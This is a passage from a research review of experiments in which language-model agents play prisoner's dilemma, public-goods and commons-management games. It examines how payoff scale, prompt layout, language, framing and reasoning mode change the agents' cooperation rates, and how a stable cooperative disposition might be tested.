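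*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), a smaller and earlier study, had older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large) play ten rounds of a three-player public-goods game in English and Vietnamese. The pot grew by a factor of 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9.

The models responded to incentives in both languages, cooperating more as the factor increased, but cooperation generally fell faster over the rounds in Vietnamese. With a cooperative persona, GPT-4o cooperated much more in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral Large behaved almost identically in both. With a selfish persona, all three models cooperated in about 2% of cases or fewer in either language. The averages come from only six to ten runs per setting, so the contrast between GPT-4o and Mistral Large deserves more weight than smaller differences between the curves.

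Huynh and colleagues report that play resembling constant defection in their prisoner's dilemma games was most common in Arabic, and they interpret the differences between languages as cultural priming. They used the same testing software, whose Arabic template contains the mistaken goal. A model that followed that goal literally would cooperate, because cooperating carries the larger penalty whatever the other player does, so the mistake doesn't straightforwardly explain the defection. But it probably made the Arabic prompt confusing, which is a simpler explanation than cultural priming.

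### The size of the payoffs

Multiplying every payoff by the same number is the cleanest of these tests, because game theory predicts no change at all. Han and colleagues ran 10,000 ten-round games of the prisoner's dilemma with five models, ten scales and five languages. The table gives cooperation rates for six of the scales, with 200 games per cell:

| | × 0.01 | × 0.1 | × 1 | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
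|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 37.9% | 45.2% | 43.5% | 40.7% | 40.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 54.0% | 57.6% | 63.3% | 66.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2% | 69.4% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6% | 49.4% | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.9% | 41.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 44.0% | 80.9% | 87.7% | 65.4% | 86.5% |

Over all ten scales, the gap between a model's highest and lowest rate was 8.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 9.5 for Qwen3, 19.0 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 24.3 for GPT-5.4 Nano and 63.6 for Grok 4.20. Even random data would show some gap, so Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the games to see how large it would be by chance. All five models had larger gaps than that.

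Averaging the models shrinks the gap to 15.4 points because some cooperated more as the numbers grew and others cooperated less. The average understates Grok's sensitivity by a factor of four and overstates Claude's.

Grok's cooperation fell from 87.7% to 65.4% when the multiplier rose from 10 to 100, then returned to 86.5% at 1,000. Larger stakes can't explain this pattern, because a player who took bigger penalties more seriously should have changed in one direction. Han and colleagues suggest that models may process unusual numbers differently. This would fit the many low cooperation rates at multipliers of 0.01 and 0.1, where the prompt contains penalties such as 0.06, but it doesn't obviously explain the dip at 100.

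In these figures, the models only partly kept their order across scales. Gemini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok each cooperated more than Claude and Qwen3 at all eight scales from 0.25 upwards, which is stronger evidence of stable differences between models than a ranking from a single prompt. But Grok, the most cooperative of the five at the ordinary scale, was the least cooperative at 0.01.

The order also depends on the persona. Half of the players were told they were cooperative and half that they were selfish. Qwen3 cooperated 7.2% of the time when told it was cooperative and 79.8% when told it was selfish. Han and colleagues think the cover story may be responsible. In a criminal interrogation, a cooperative suspect could be one who helps the other suspect or one who helps the police. If Qwen3 took "cooperative" in the second sense, it may have followed the instruction even though its choices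 counted as defection.

The persona's effect also depended on payoff size. At scales of 0.25 and above, the cooperative persona raised Claude's cooperation by 20.7 points and Gemini's by 22.4 compared with the selfish one. At the two smallest scales, it lowered Claude's by 22.2 points and Gemini's by 45.6. A researcher who tested only one scale could therefore have concluded either that the cooperative persona increased cooperation or that it reduced it. Huynh and colleagues had already found in 2025 that smaller payoffs made GPT-4o defect more and Mistral Large defect less.

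### Large effects and null results together

Rewording changed the behaviour of most of the models here. But the same change could reverse one model's behaviour and barely affect another's, so the wording alone isn't enough to predict the result. These experiments mostly show how particular models respond to particular wordings. The studies often sampled many games, but most compared only two or three versions of the text, so it is risky to extend a result to lists, moral language or friendship stories in general.

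| Change | Model | Effect on cooperation | Sample per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona from prose to list | GPT-5.2 | 98.2% → 23.0% | 30 games |
| Persona from prose to list | Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 points | 30 games |
| Persona from prose to list | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.3 points | 30 games |
| Persona from prose to table | GPT-5.2 | −1.2 points, not significant | 30 games |
| Moralised game text | GPT-5.2 | +19.3 points | 30 games |
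| Moralised game text | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.8 points, not significant | 30 games |
| Memory layout | DeepSeek-V3.2 | at most 1.0 point, not significant | 30 games |
| Vote described for the group | 82 models | 4.3% → 68.8% chose B | 1,640 answers |
| Vote described for the group | 3 DeepSeek models | 25% → 35% chose B, could be chance | 60 answers |
| Business to friends, prisoner's dilemma | GPT-4 | 0% → 98.7% | 300 runs, read from charts |
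| Business to friends, prisoner's delight | GPT-4 | 100% → 100% | 300 runs, read from charts |
| English or Vietnamese, cooperative persona | Mistral Large | almost none | about 10 runs |
| Payoff size | Grok 4.20 | between 27.4% and 91.0% | 200 games |
| Payoff size | Claude Haiku 4.5 | between 37.1% and 45.2% | 200 games |

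## Do larger, newer and reasoning models cooperate more reliably?

If more capable models cooperated more reliably, many of the problems caused by wording might disappear as models improve. The evidence is mixed. In 2024, only the larger models sustained the shared resources in GovSim, which suggests that capability helps. From 2025 on, however, several studies found that reasoning models cooperate less than ordinary ones, with o1-mini's free-riding as one example. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) summarizes the later work as showing that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation.

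### Six games with and without reasoning

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models from four companies, with and without reasoning. Each model played six one-shot games 100 times each, three of which measure cooperation. In the dictator game, a player decides how many of 100 points to give to a partner who has none. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can keep 100 points or give them to the other, who receives 200. In the public-goods game, each of four players can keep 100 points or put them into a pot that is doubled and split equally among all four.

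Whatever the others do, a player earns 100 fewer points by cooperating than by defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, and 50 fewer in the public-goods game, so defection is the dominant strategy in both. The prompts label the options A and B and give the model no goal.

| | Share given, dictator game | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation, public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
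| o1 | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every game and every model family, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet offers the cleanest comparison because it is one model with its thinking mode on or off. Its cooperation barely changed in the two dilemmas. The other pairs are separately released models, which Li and Shirado assume share the same foundations, so some of the large drops may come from differences in training rather than from reasoning before answering. DeepSeek-V3 also shows that a model can defect almost every time without long reasoning.

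The cooperative option was always A, which could have inflated some of the high rates. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose A in at least 96% of its answers in each of the four games with two options. But a habit of choosing A can't explain why it gave away 47 points in the dictator game, where it had to name a number.

The other three games measure punishment, such as giving up 6 points to take 30 from somebody who has treated another player badly. GPT-4o punished such offenders 98% of the time and o1 59%. Gemini's reasoning model also punished less than its ordinary one, but DeepSeek-R1 punished these offenders every time, compared with 95% for DeepSeek-V3. Reasoning thus had a less consistent effect on punishment than on cooperation.

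### Making one model think longer

Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o play the public-goods game with a set number of reasoning steps. It cooperated in 96% of trials with no reasoning steps, far fewer with five or six, and 33% with fifteen. In a separate test, they showed GPT-4o its first answer and asked it to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again. This cut its cooperation rate by more than half.

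Training can't explain these drops, because the model was the same throughout. So longer reasoning can reduce cooperation, at least in GPT-4o. In one recorded chain of reasoning, the last step was to consider the uncertainty and ensure self-interest, although the prompt contained no instruction to be self-interested. The model seems to have adopted that goal itself once it began to analyse the game, which suggests how reasoning can reduce cooperation.

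The reflection result is harder to interpret because asking a model to answer again may suggest that its first answer was wrong. DeepSeek-V3 would be a good control because it usually defects. If the request made it switch to cooperation just as often, the request would be causing models to change their answers, whatever they were.

### Groups that mix both kinds of model

In the next experiment, GPT-4o and o1 played ten rounds of the public-goods game in groups of four, with zero to four o1 agents per group and 100 runs per combination. The prompts described future interaction as uncertain and included no advance notice that the game would repeat. After each round, they reported the results and offered another 100 points.

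Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. These figures appear to be how much more each group earned than if its agents had kept all their points. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so contributing in all 40 decisions would add 4,000. If that interpretation is right, the GPT-4o groups contributed in about 98% of their decisions and the o1 groups in about 19%.

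When two GPT-4o agents played with two o1 agents, GPT-4o started at 95% cooperation and o1 at 20%. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 more, evidently in response to their partners, and the group ended below 50%. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. The prompts concealed the length of the game, so the experiment tests how models behave when they are unsure how long it will last. It does not show whether o1 could have planned ahead if it had known there would be ten rounds.

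### A reminder about the total score

A repeated game with a known length is a better test of planning. In *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), five small open-weight models played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas with the standard payoffs. The prompt included the number of rounds and an instruction to maximise the model's total score.

The opponents were four programs that chose their moves at random, with probabilities that depended on the last round. The two generous programs opened with cooperation, always cooperated after the model cooperated, and sometimes cooperated after it defected. The two extortionate programs opened with defection, sometimes defected after mutual cooperation, and never cooperated right after the model defected.

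Jung and colleagues measure reciprocity in two ways. Regime discrimination is the model's cooperation rate with the generous programs minus its rate with the extortionate ones. The conditional cooperation drop is

P(cooperate | both cooperated) − P(cooperate | the model cooperated and the opponent defected).

A player that always cooperates scores zero on both, and so does one that always defects.

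| | Reasoning model | Regime discrimination | Conditional cooperation drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | yes | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | yes | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | no | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B with reminder | yes | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with reminder | no | −0.10 | −0.18 |

Among the reasoning models, Olmo hardly distinguished between opponents and DeepSeek's did so only moderately. Jung and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are short-sighted, yet two of the three reciprocated better than either ordinary model. Other results in *SODE* also complicate the claim that reasoning makes models selfish. In one-shot games with no information about the opponent, the reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and the ordinary ones 20%, though with only ten trials per model.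 Li and Shirado found the opposite. When two agents in a group of five had a persona of patient cooperation, the other three cooperated about 9 percentage points more if they were reasoning models and 10 points less if they were ordinary ones.

The evidence for short-sightedness comes mainly from Qwen3's written reasoning. In one round, it assumed that the opponent would cooperate with probability p. Cooperating would then earn 3p points on average, and defecting would earn 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1. Defecting always earns more under this assumption, so Qwen3 defected. This reasoning is correct for a single-round game, but it ignores how the current move affects the opponent's later moves.

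Jung and colleagues therefore added a sentence warning that the best choice for a single round may not give the highest total over the whole game. When they tried it on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3's regime discrimination rose from 0.53 to 0.80, while Llama's hardly changed. The summary table in *SODE* compares 0.80 with 0.29, the average of all three reasoning models, instead of Qwen3's own 0.53, which makes the gain look almost twice as large as it was. The warning mainly made Qwen3 cooperate more steadily with the generous programs. Its response to betrayal was already strong without the warning.

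The reminder doesn't change the game, because the payoffs, the length and the goal of maximising the total stay the same. It could correct Qwen3's mistake, or it could be a cue that the experimenter wants cooperation. The programs' published probabilities show what a player could expect to earn over 30 rounds:

| Opponent | Always cooperating | Always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 55 | 30 |
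| Mildly extortionate | 73 | 30 |
| Mildly generous | 90 | 50 |
| Strongly generous | 90 | 69 |

Constant cooperation beats constant defection against all four programs, so the reminder was true, and Qwen3 had been losing points by calculating its payoff for only one round. The reminder moved Qwen3 towards the better choice against the generous programs. Its cooperation with the extortionate programs collapsed quickly with or without the reminder, although giving in would have earned it roughly twice as much. A model that knew how to maximise its total would have cooperated with all four programs and scored close to zero on regime discrimination, so that measure rewards refusing to be exploited more than it rewards foresight.

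Qwen3 may never have had the chance to learn that cooperating with the extortionate programs would raise its total payoff, because they open with defection and keep defecting against a player who defects in return. The reminder describes exactly the error in Qwen3's reasoning, so it more likely worked by correcting that error, but the experiment can't rule out that it acted as a cue to cooperate. An opponent that chooses by coin toss each round would distinguish these explanations. Defecting against it gives the highest payoff both in each round and in total, so a model that had only corrected its calculation should still defect, while one following a cue should cooperate more.

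### GovSim results since 2025

Recent GovSim studies mostly change the game, so their baselines are only loosely comparable with those from 2024. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) removed the group discussion and ran 50 games per story with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model from February 2026, with its thinking mode off. It reports survival as the share of the twelve months that the resource lasted. The table converts these shares to months and includes GPT-4o's results without discussion, from the original study, for comparison.

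| Average months survived | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.5, ordinary prompt | 5.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5, predicting the others first | 7.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5, Theory of Scene prompt | 11.9 | 8.6 | 10.1 |

The newer model did worse than GPT-4o under the ordinary prompt, but it is fairly small, and the two studies' prompts differ in other ways. Its results also depended heavily on how the prompt structured its answer. The Theory of Scene prompt instructs each agent to work out whether the resource is shared and whether what one agent takes is lost to the others, and then to take only its own share.

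The agents' first harvests in the pasture show two different mistakes. Under the ordinary prompt, many agents correctly worked out that half the stock could regrow, then asked for that half as if nobody else were harvesting. Agents that had to predict the others' behavior expected heavy grazing and tried to harvest first. More ability would probably help agents account for the others' harvests more than it would reduce their distrust.

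Even the best prompt did not make the agents reliable. In games of up to 120 months, half of the pasture runs had ended by month 12 and half of the river runs by month 28. The agents usually harvested at the sustainable level until one month when they divided up the whole stock instead of the half that could regrow.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* kept the discussion but added the risk of starvation. Its models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. When the lake was healthy and the agents could not make laws, 72.5% of the groups reached round twelve with at least one member left, though only about half did so without anyone starving. These models can often sustain a fishery, but not reliably.

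The same study is one of the few to test reasoning in a commons. When the lake could no longer feed everyone and the agents could make laws, turning on extended thinking raised the number of groups that avoided starvation from 1 in 40 to 11 in 40 (p = 0.006 before correction for multiple tests). All eleven did so by expelling some members so that the rest could eat. Reasoning helped the groups find and pass a workable plan, though it is debatable whether such a plan counts as cooperation.

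*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* also kept the discussion, and added statements about how the agents felt towards each other. Its score out of 100 combines survival, restraint, income and equality. In groups of three, replacing mutual affection with mutual hostility lowered GPT-4.1's score by 81 points, GPT-4.1-mini's by 68 and Llama-3.3-70B's by 37. Qwen-3-32B's score fell by 25 points, which could be chance.

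The larger GPT model was no steadier than the smaller one. This may not be a defect, because the prompt told agents to consider these attitudes in all their decisions, and a more capable model may follow that instruction more closely. Stating that all relations were neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons with a prompt that left relationships out, which is harder to justify.

There seem to be no GovSim results yet for the leading models of late 2026. Most of the newest models tested are small or mid-sized, and Yuan and colleagues ran their tests with reasoning switched off. This evidence therefore doesn't show whether the strongest reasoning models would keep the lake's fish stock from collapsing.

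### Does ability help only where restraint pays?

More capable models may be better at pursuing their own income, which would reconcile the findings. Careful calculation leads to defection in a one-shot dilemma, as in CoopEval, where the newer models almost always defected without added rules. In a fishery, the same calculation leads to restraint, because the models earn nothing once the lake is empty.

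The game that Borah ran with four equal agents allows a test of this idea, because it contains both situations. If the agents take Z dollars in total from a full pool of $120, together they earn

Z/3 + (120 − Z) = 120 − 2Z/3.

The group therefore does best by taking nothing. But each agent gains a third of every dollar it takes and loses only a quarter of it, and the pool refills completely as long as Z is at most 60. A selfish agent that plans ahead should take its safe share of $15 in each of the first eleven rounds and the maximum of $30 in the last. Four such agents would earn $920 in total.

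| | Group's total earnings |
|---|---|
| Selfish agents that plan ahead | $920 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | $920 |
| GPT-5 | $925 |
| o3 | $929 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $1,032 |
| GPT-4o | $1,052 |
| Agents that take nothing | $1,440 |

All five of these models had a survival rate of 100%, but they did not cooperate equally. GPT-5 and o3 earned almost exactly what a selfish but far-sighted plan predicts. GPT-4o's agents each took about $12 per round, less than the pool could sustain, and the group earned more as a result. These results support the idea that newer models preserve a resource to protect their own income and give up little for others. However, Llama-3.3-70B, a non-reasoning model from 2024, matched the selfish plan to the dollar, so the pattern doesn't require a new model or a reasoning one. The reasoning model o4-mini did not reliably keep the pool from collapsing.

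Other results fit less well, since two capable models failed to cooperate where cooperation would have earned more or required no sacrifice. GPT-5 as king ruined the pool after about four rounds on average, and the group earned $185. In the company game run by Yadav and colleagues, o3's agents withheld information they could have shared at no loss to themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an exception in the other direction. With extended thinking, it still cooperated in one-shot games where defection earned more. Reasoning seems to make a model pursue its adopted goal more consistently, but that goal isn't always its own income, and the model may still calculate over too few rounds.

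A cleaner test would use one model with thinking on and off, and vary only whether contributing raises a player's own payoff. In Li and Shirado's public-goods game, the pot is doubled and shared among four players, so contributing 100 points returns 50 to the giver. If the pot were multiplied by five, the giver would get back 125, and even a selfish player should contribute everything. If reasoning makes models follow their own payoffs, contributions with thinking on should jump from almost nothing to almost everything once the multiplier passes four, and should change more gradually with thinking off. Huynh and colleagues varied the multiplier in a three-player game but stopped at 2.9, just below the threshold of three above which contributing benefits the giver.

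## Does sensitivity to framing rule out a disposition?

The way a game is presented also affects how much people cooperate, yet psychologists have good evidence that people have lasting dispositions. A language model that changes its behaviour under a new frame may therefore have one too. The change is stronger evidence against a disposition when the frame only rearranges the text than when it gives the model information about the other players, because that information can be a reason to act differently.

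### Why names matter to people

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross had Stanford undergraduates and Israeli fighter pilots play a multi-round prisoner's dilemma. They called it the Wall Street Game for half of each group and the Community Game for the other half. According to a blog summary, *Paper - The name of the game* (2012), the Community name raised first-round cooperation by about 30 to 40 percentage points or more in both groups. *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game* reports that this name made the American students more than twice as likely to cooperate.

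Residential assistants who knew the students and instructors who knew the pilots had predicted who would cooperate, but they could not tell cooperators from defectors. They also underestimated the effect of the game's name, expecting it to change the cooperation rate by only 15 to 20 points.

This is evidence that reputations predict play poorly, not that people lack dispositions. An instructor knows how a pilot behaves in training, which may have little to do with how the pilot plays for points against a stranger. A person's choices in one such game could still predict their choices in another.

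A game's name could change a player's preferences, so that the player cares more about the other's welfare, or it could change the player's beliefs about what the other will do. *Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) separated these explanations using a prisoner's dilemma described neutrally except for its name. People cooperated more when it was called the Community Game than when it was called the Stock Market Game. The difference vanished when only one of the two players had a choice to make. The name could still have made that player more generous, but there was no choice by the other player to predict, so the result suggests that the name works by changing beliefs.

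The difference also disappeared when the players moved one after the other. This is slightly weaker evidence, because the first player still has to guess how the second will respond.

Later results are mostly consistent with this. *Do People Care about Social Context?* (Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2011) used a dictator game, in which only one person decides, and found no sensitivity to the frame, according to *Investigating Dishonesty*. *Investigating Dishonesty* also cites an exception, a dictator game described in terms of taxes, where the frame did matter. That frame was meant to remind Americans of their political party, so it may have changed what they thought was right.

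A game's name doesn't have a fixed effect either. In the repeated game of *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), people contributed more when the game was named after Wall Street than when it was named after Community. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for what players expected of others and what they thought others expected of them. Dispositions still matter alongside beliefs. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* found mixed effects of framing in public-goods games, but people's social preferences and their beliefs about others both predicted how much they contributed.

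### Stable patterns of if and then

In 1995, the psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that a personality is a set of if-then patterns, which would explain how it can be stable while behaviour changes with the situation. They drew on observations of children at a summer camp. Two children could be equally aggressive on average, but one mostly when an adult gave a warning and the other mostly when another child approached. Each child's pattern tended to recur over the summer, so averaging across situations would have hidden what was most stable about each child.

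Many people seem to cooperate in social dilemmas if they expect others to. Suppose a player cooperates whenever she thinks the other is at least 60% likely to do so. If the name "Community Game" raises her estimate to 70% and "Wall Street Game" lowers it to 40%, she will cooperate in the first game and defect in the second, even though her disposition is the same in both.

But if every stable if-then pattern counted as a disposition, every regularity would be one. GPT-5.2 nearly always cooperated when its persona was written as a paragraph and rarely did when it was a bulleted list. That could be called a stable if-then pattern too, since it held over 30 games per layout. Mischel and Shoda avoided this problem by defining the "if" by what a situation means to the person, such as a threat or a friendly approach, and a bulleted list has no meaning of that kind.

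The layout could still have worked through beliefs. If a copy in self-play assumed that its opponent had the same prompt, a bulleted list might have led it to expect defection. A game against a fixed program is the equivalent of Ellingsen and colleagues' one-player version, because the program never receives the prompt and its moves can't depend on it. The name effect in people disappeared when the name gave no information about the other player's choice. The layout effect in GPT-5.2 was smaller against fixed programs than in self-play, but cooperation still changed by 27 points on average.

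### What would count as a disposition

A disposition to cooperate should persist through irrelevant changes to the prompt and respond sensibly to relevant ones, such as changes to the incentives or to what the model knows about its partner. It should also predict how the model behaves in a different game.

Some models meet one of these criteria and fail another. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating when Payne and Alloui-Cros made another round unlikely, which is sensible. But new versions of the same persona also lowered its cooperation by 36 points. Its choices seem to depend on both the incentives and the text of the prompt.

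Other models behave steadily even when the incentives change. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) used a collective-risk dilemma, in which players pay towards a shared target and, if the group misses it, risk losing the money they have kept. Most of the models paid about their fair share at every probability of loss, including zero, when paying achieved nothing. The study calls this nearly flat response a default, a term it uses to describe behaviour rather than reasoning. A default would easily meet the criterion that behaviour should stay the same under irrelevant changes, but it fails the criterion that behaviour should respond to relevant ones.

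#### Fixed and changing partners

Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested a relevant change for which human results were available. Five small open models played 100 rounds, either with the same partner or with a partner that, according to the prompt, kept changing. Cooperation should fall when partners change, because a player who never meets the same partner twice can't be punished by the one it exploited. The models chose between Blue, which meant cooperating, and Yellow, which meant defecting. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with the same payoffs and about 90 people per condition.

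| Cooperation rate | Same partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Phi-mini-MoE | 28.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% |

Llama-3.1-8B also cooperated more with changing partners, and Falcon 7B's cooperation rate stayed above 87% in both conditions. Only Gemma showed a noticeable drop, and it was small. Gao and Raffo conclude that several of the models have a strong default tendency to cooperate.

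The evidence for that is weak. Each model played one series of 100 rounds per condition, and the rounds in a series depend on each other, so Phi's rise could be due to chance in its opening moves. The prompt for changing partners also left out the history of play with a particular opponent, and the partner had no memory, so the conditions differed in more than the announcement. Qwen's perfect score may not reflect cooperation, because the models had to answer with B or Y, and B was both listed first and always the cooperative option. Swapping which colour meant cooperation would show whether Qwen was cooperating or just answering B.

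These models are also small and several generations old. CoopEval tested much more capable models and found that cooperation fell when partners changed, as it does in people. Therefore, not all language models are insensitive to their partners.

### How much depends on the model and how much on the story

It is possible to put a number on how far behaviour depends on the model. GovSim is a convenient example because Piatti and colleagues tested every model in all three stories. Here again are the survival rates of the three best models, now with an average for each story:

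| | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40.0% |
| Average | 86.7% | 33.3% | 20.0% | 46.7% |

The usual method adds up squared distances from the overall average of 46.7. Over all nine cells, these come to 12,800. If each model always scored its own average, whatever the story, the sum would be

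3 × (6.7² + 0² + 6.7²) ≈ 267,

where the 3 stands for the three stories. If each story always gave its own average, whatever the model, the sum would be

3 × (40² + 13.3² + 26.7²) ≈ 7,467.

The remaining 5,067 comes from particular combinations, such as Claude 3 Opus doing unusually well in the pasture, together with chance. The same calculation for all 13 models in the study's main comparison gives a very different picture:

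| | Three best models | All 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 267 (2%) | 14,790 (52%) |
| Story | 7,467 (58%) | 2,728 (10%) |
| Combination and chance | 5,067 (40%) | 10,872 (38%) |
| Total | 12,800 | 28,390 |

Eight of the ten added models never kept a resource alive for the year in any story. These eight make the differences between models much larger, because they score zero everywhere and GPT-4o scores far higher. They also make the stories look more alike, because a model that always fails scores the same in each one. The average for the fishery falls from 87% to 25%, and the averages for the pasture and the river fall to 8% and 6%.

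Both answers are correct, but to different questions. Someone choosing between GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B to manage a fishery should pay attention to the model, but someone choosing among the three best models would have learned almost nothing from their average scores and a great deal from knowing the story. A
 statement such as "half of cooperation is due to the model" is therefore meaningless unless we know which models and stories it is based on.

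Chance also matters because each cell has only five runs. If the runs were independent, the estimated noise variance of a survival rate p would be p(1 − p)/4. This also happens to average 267 squared percentage points over the nine cells of the three best models. Noise alone would be expected to add about 533 (twice that) to the model row and 1,067 (four times that) to the combination row. The three models differed less than would be expected from noise alone, so there is no sign that any of them was generally better at preserving resources. Subtracting the expected noise would leave about four fifths of the combination row, which suggests that the models really did respond differently to the stories.

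Among the three best models, the choice of model still matters least when we measure average months survived instead of survival rates. Its share is 10%, compared with 45% for the story and 45% for the rest.

### Crossing models, frames and games

GovSim can't settle whether models have dispositions, because its three stories differ in several details at once and all present the same kind of game. A proper test would have every model play several different kinds of game, each under several frames. Some frames should differ only in irrelevant details, such as layout, and others in relevant ones, such as what the model is told about its partner.

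Affonso's platform already covers much of the range of games. Ten of its 38 games are about cooperation, including one with a shared stock of 100 units and one in which a group splits a restaurant bill equally. Four are prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. In three of these, mutual cooperation earns 3 points and mutual defection 1, while defecting against a cooperator earns 5, 6 or 7. For the threat of permanent defection to sustain cooperation, the chance of another round must be at least 1/2, 3/5 or 2/3, respectively. A model that responds to the payoffs should therefore cooperate no more when the reward for defecting is 7 than when it is 5.

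In the harshest version, two players who take turns exploiting each other alternate between 7 and 0 points, for an average of 3.5, which is more than the 3 they get by always cooperating. Such a pair would appear to cooperate only half the time, so researchers would need to look at the sequence of moves as well as the cooperation rate.

Such a test could use 50 games per cell. The difference between two cooperation rates near 50% would then have a standard error of 10 percentage points, compared with 32 for five games per cell. Testing ten models with six frames and four types of game would take 12,000 games, which is feasible, since Han and colleagues ran 10,000 for their study of payoff size.

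Running more games can't make up for testing too few wordings. Suppose a model's cooperation typically varies by 20 points from one irrelevant wording to another. Its average over six wordings would still be uncertain by about 8 points as an estimate for wordings in general, even with a million games per wording. Reducing that to 5 points would take 16 wordings, far more than the two or three that most existing experiments compare.

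Researchers should then test whether the results predict behavior in other games. They could estimate each model's cooperativeness from half the frames of one game and use that estimate to predict the model's choices in another game with new frames. If these predictions were no better than assuming that every model behaves like the average one, the models would have no general disposition to cooperate, even if each looked stable within a single game. The comparison should also control for ability, because a model that misreads payoff tables will do so in every game.

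### Sorting changes by relevance

Somebody has to decide which changes count as relevant, and researchers may be tempted to do so after seeing the results. Ye and colleagues proposed a procedure to prevent this in May 2026, which they call the Social Simulation Audit Card. It has five steps:

1. State the claim and what has to stay true for it to hold.
2. List the changes to test, and explain which are relevant to the claim.
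3. Before looking at any results, fix the alternative versions, the models, the number of runs and how much change would be acceptable.
4. Report the size of each effect and its uncertainty.
5. Classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive.

If a relevant change has a large effect on cooperation, a claim about the model's disposition holds only under certain conditions, which researchers should name. If the change is irrelevant, the claim may be about the prompt rather than the model. In their games with GPT-5.2, Ye and colleagues classed the game's description as relevant and the layouts of the persona and the memory as irrelevant. They concluded that a claim of stable cooperation would be sensitive to implementation because of the persona layout. The memory layout had small effects, and whether these matter depends on how much variation the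 researchers decided in advance to tolerate.

Whether a feature of the framing is relevant or a nuisance depends on the claim being tested. The word "exploit" in a moralised prompt is relevant to a claim about how models respond to norms, but a nuisance in a study of how they respond to payoffs. The procedure also doesn't require every study to test everything. Researchers need more evidence to explain why agents cooperate than to look for ideas, and they need the most when the result may guide policy.

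The results of an audit can be unstable. Ye and colleagues also simulated 100 GPT-5.2 agents discussing AI regulation on a social network, and measured how strongly agents tended to interact with others who shared their opinion. In May, they reported that doubling the number of posts each agent saw increased this clustering by 0.030 on a scale from −1 to 1, while changing how often agents became active had no significant effect. In October, they reported the reverse for the same model, with activity having a clear effect and the number of posts changing clustering by only 0.001. They had warned in the May version that finding no effect of activity did not prove robustness. It seems wise to repeat an audit before relying on it.

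### Recognising the game or the test

A model may recognize a prisoner's dilemma even when the prompt disguises it with a new story. If it then relies on what it has read about the game, the new story will have changed less than the experimenter thinks. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue that recognition may explain why Llama-3-8B defected when the prompt named the game.

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) measured recognition in a simpler case, tic-tac-toe with its rules rewritten to hide the game. Models played 100 games per version, and the researchers counted how often the written reasoning identified the game as tic-tac-toe. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did so consistently under every disguise. In one version, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 named the game less often than several smaller models but played at least as well, so a model can evidently play competently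 without naming the game. Actual recognition rates could be higher than those measured, since a model may recognise a game without writing it down.

Tic-tac-toe has no conflict between self-interest and the good of the group, so these results can't show whether recognizing a game changes cooperation. But they do show that a neutral disguise is hard to find. One version was based on the magic square, which is itself a well-known puzzle, so it may have replaced one familiar game with another. Gao and Raffo used the labels Blue and Yellow to try to hide the prisoner's dilemma, but the payoffs still follow the textbook pattern.

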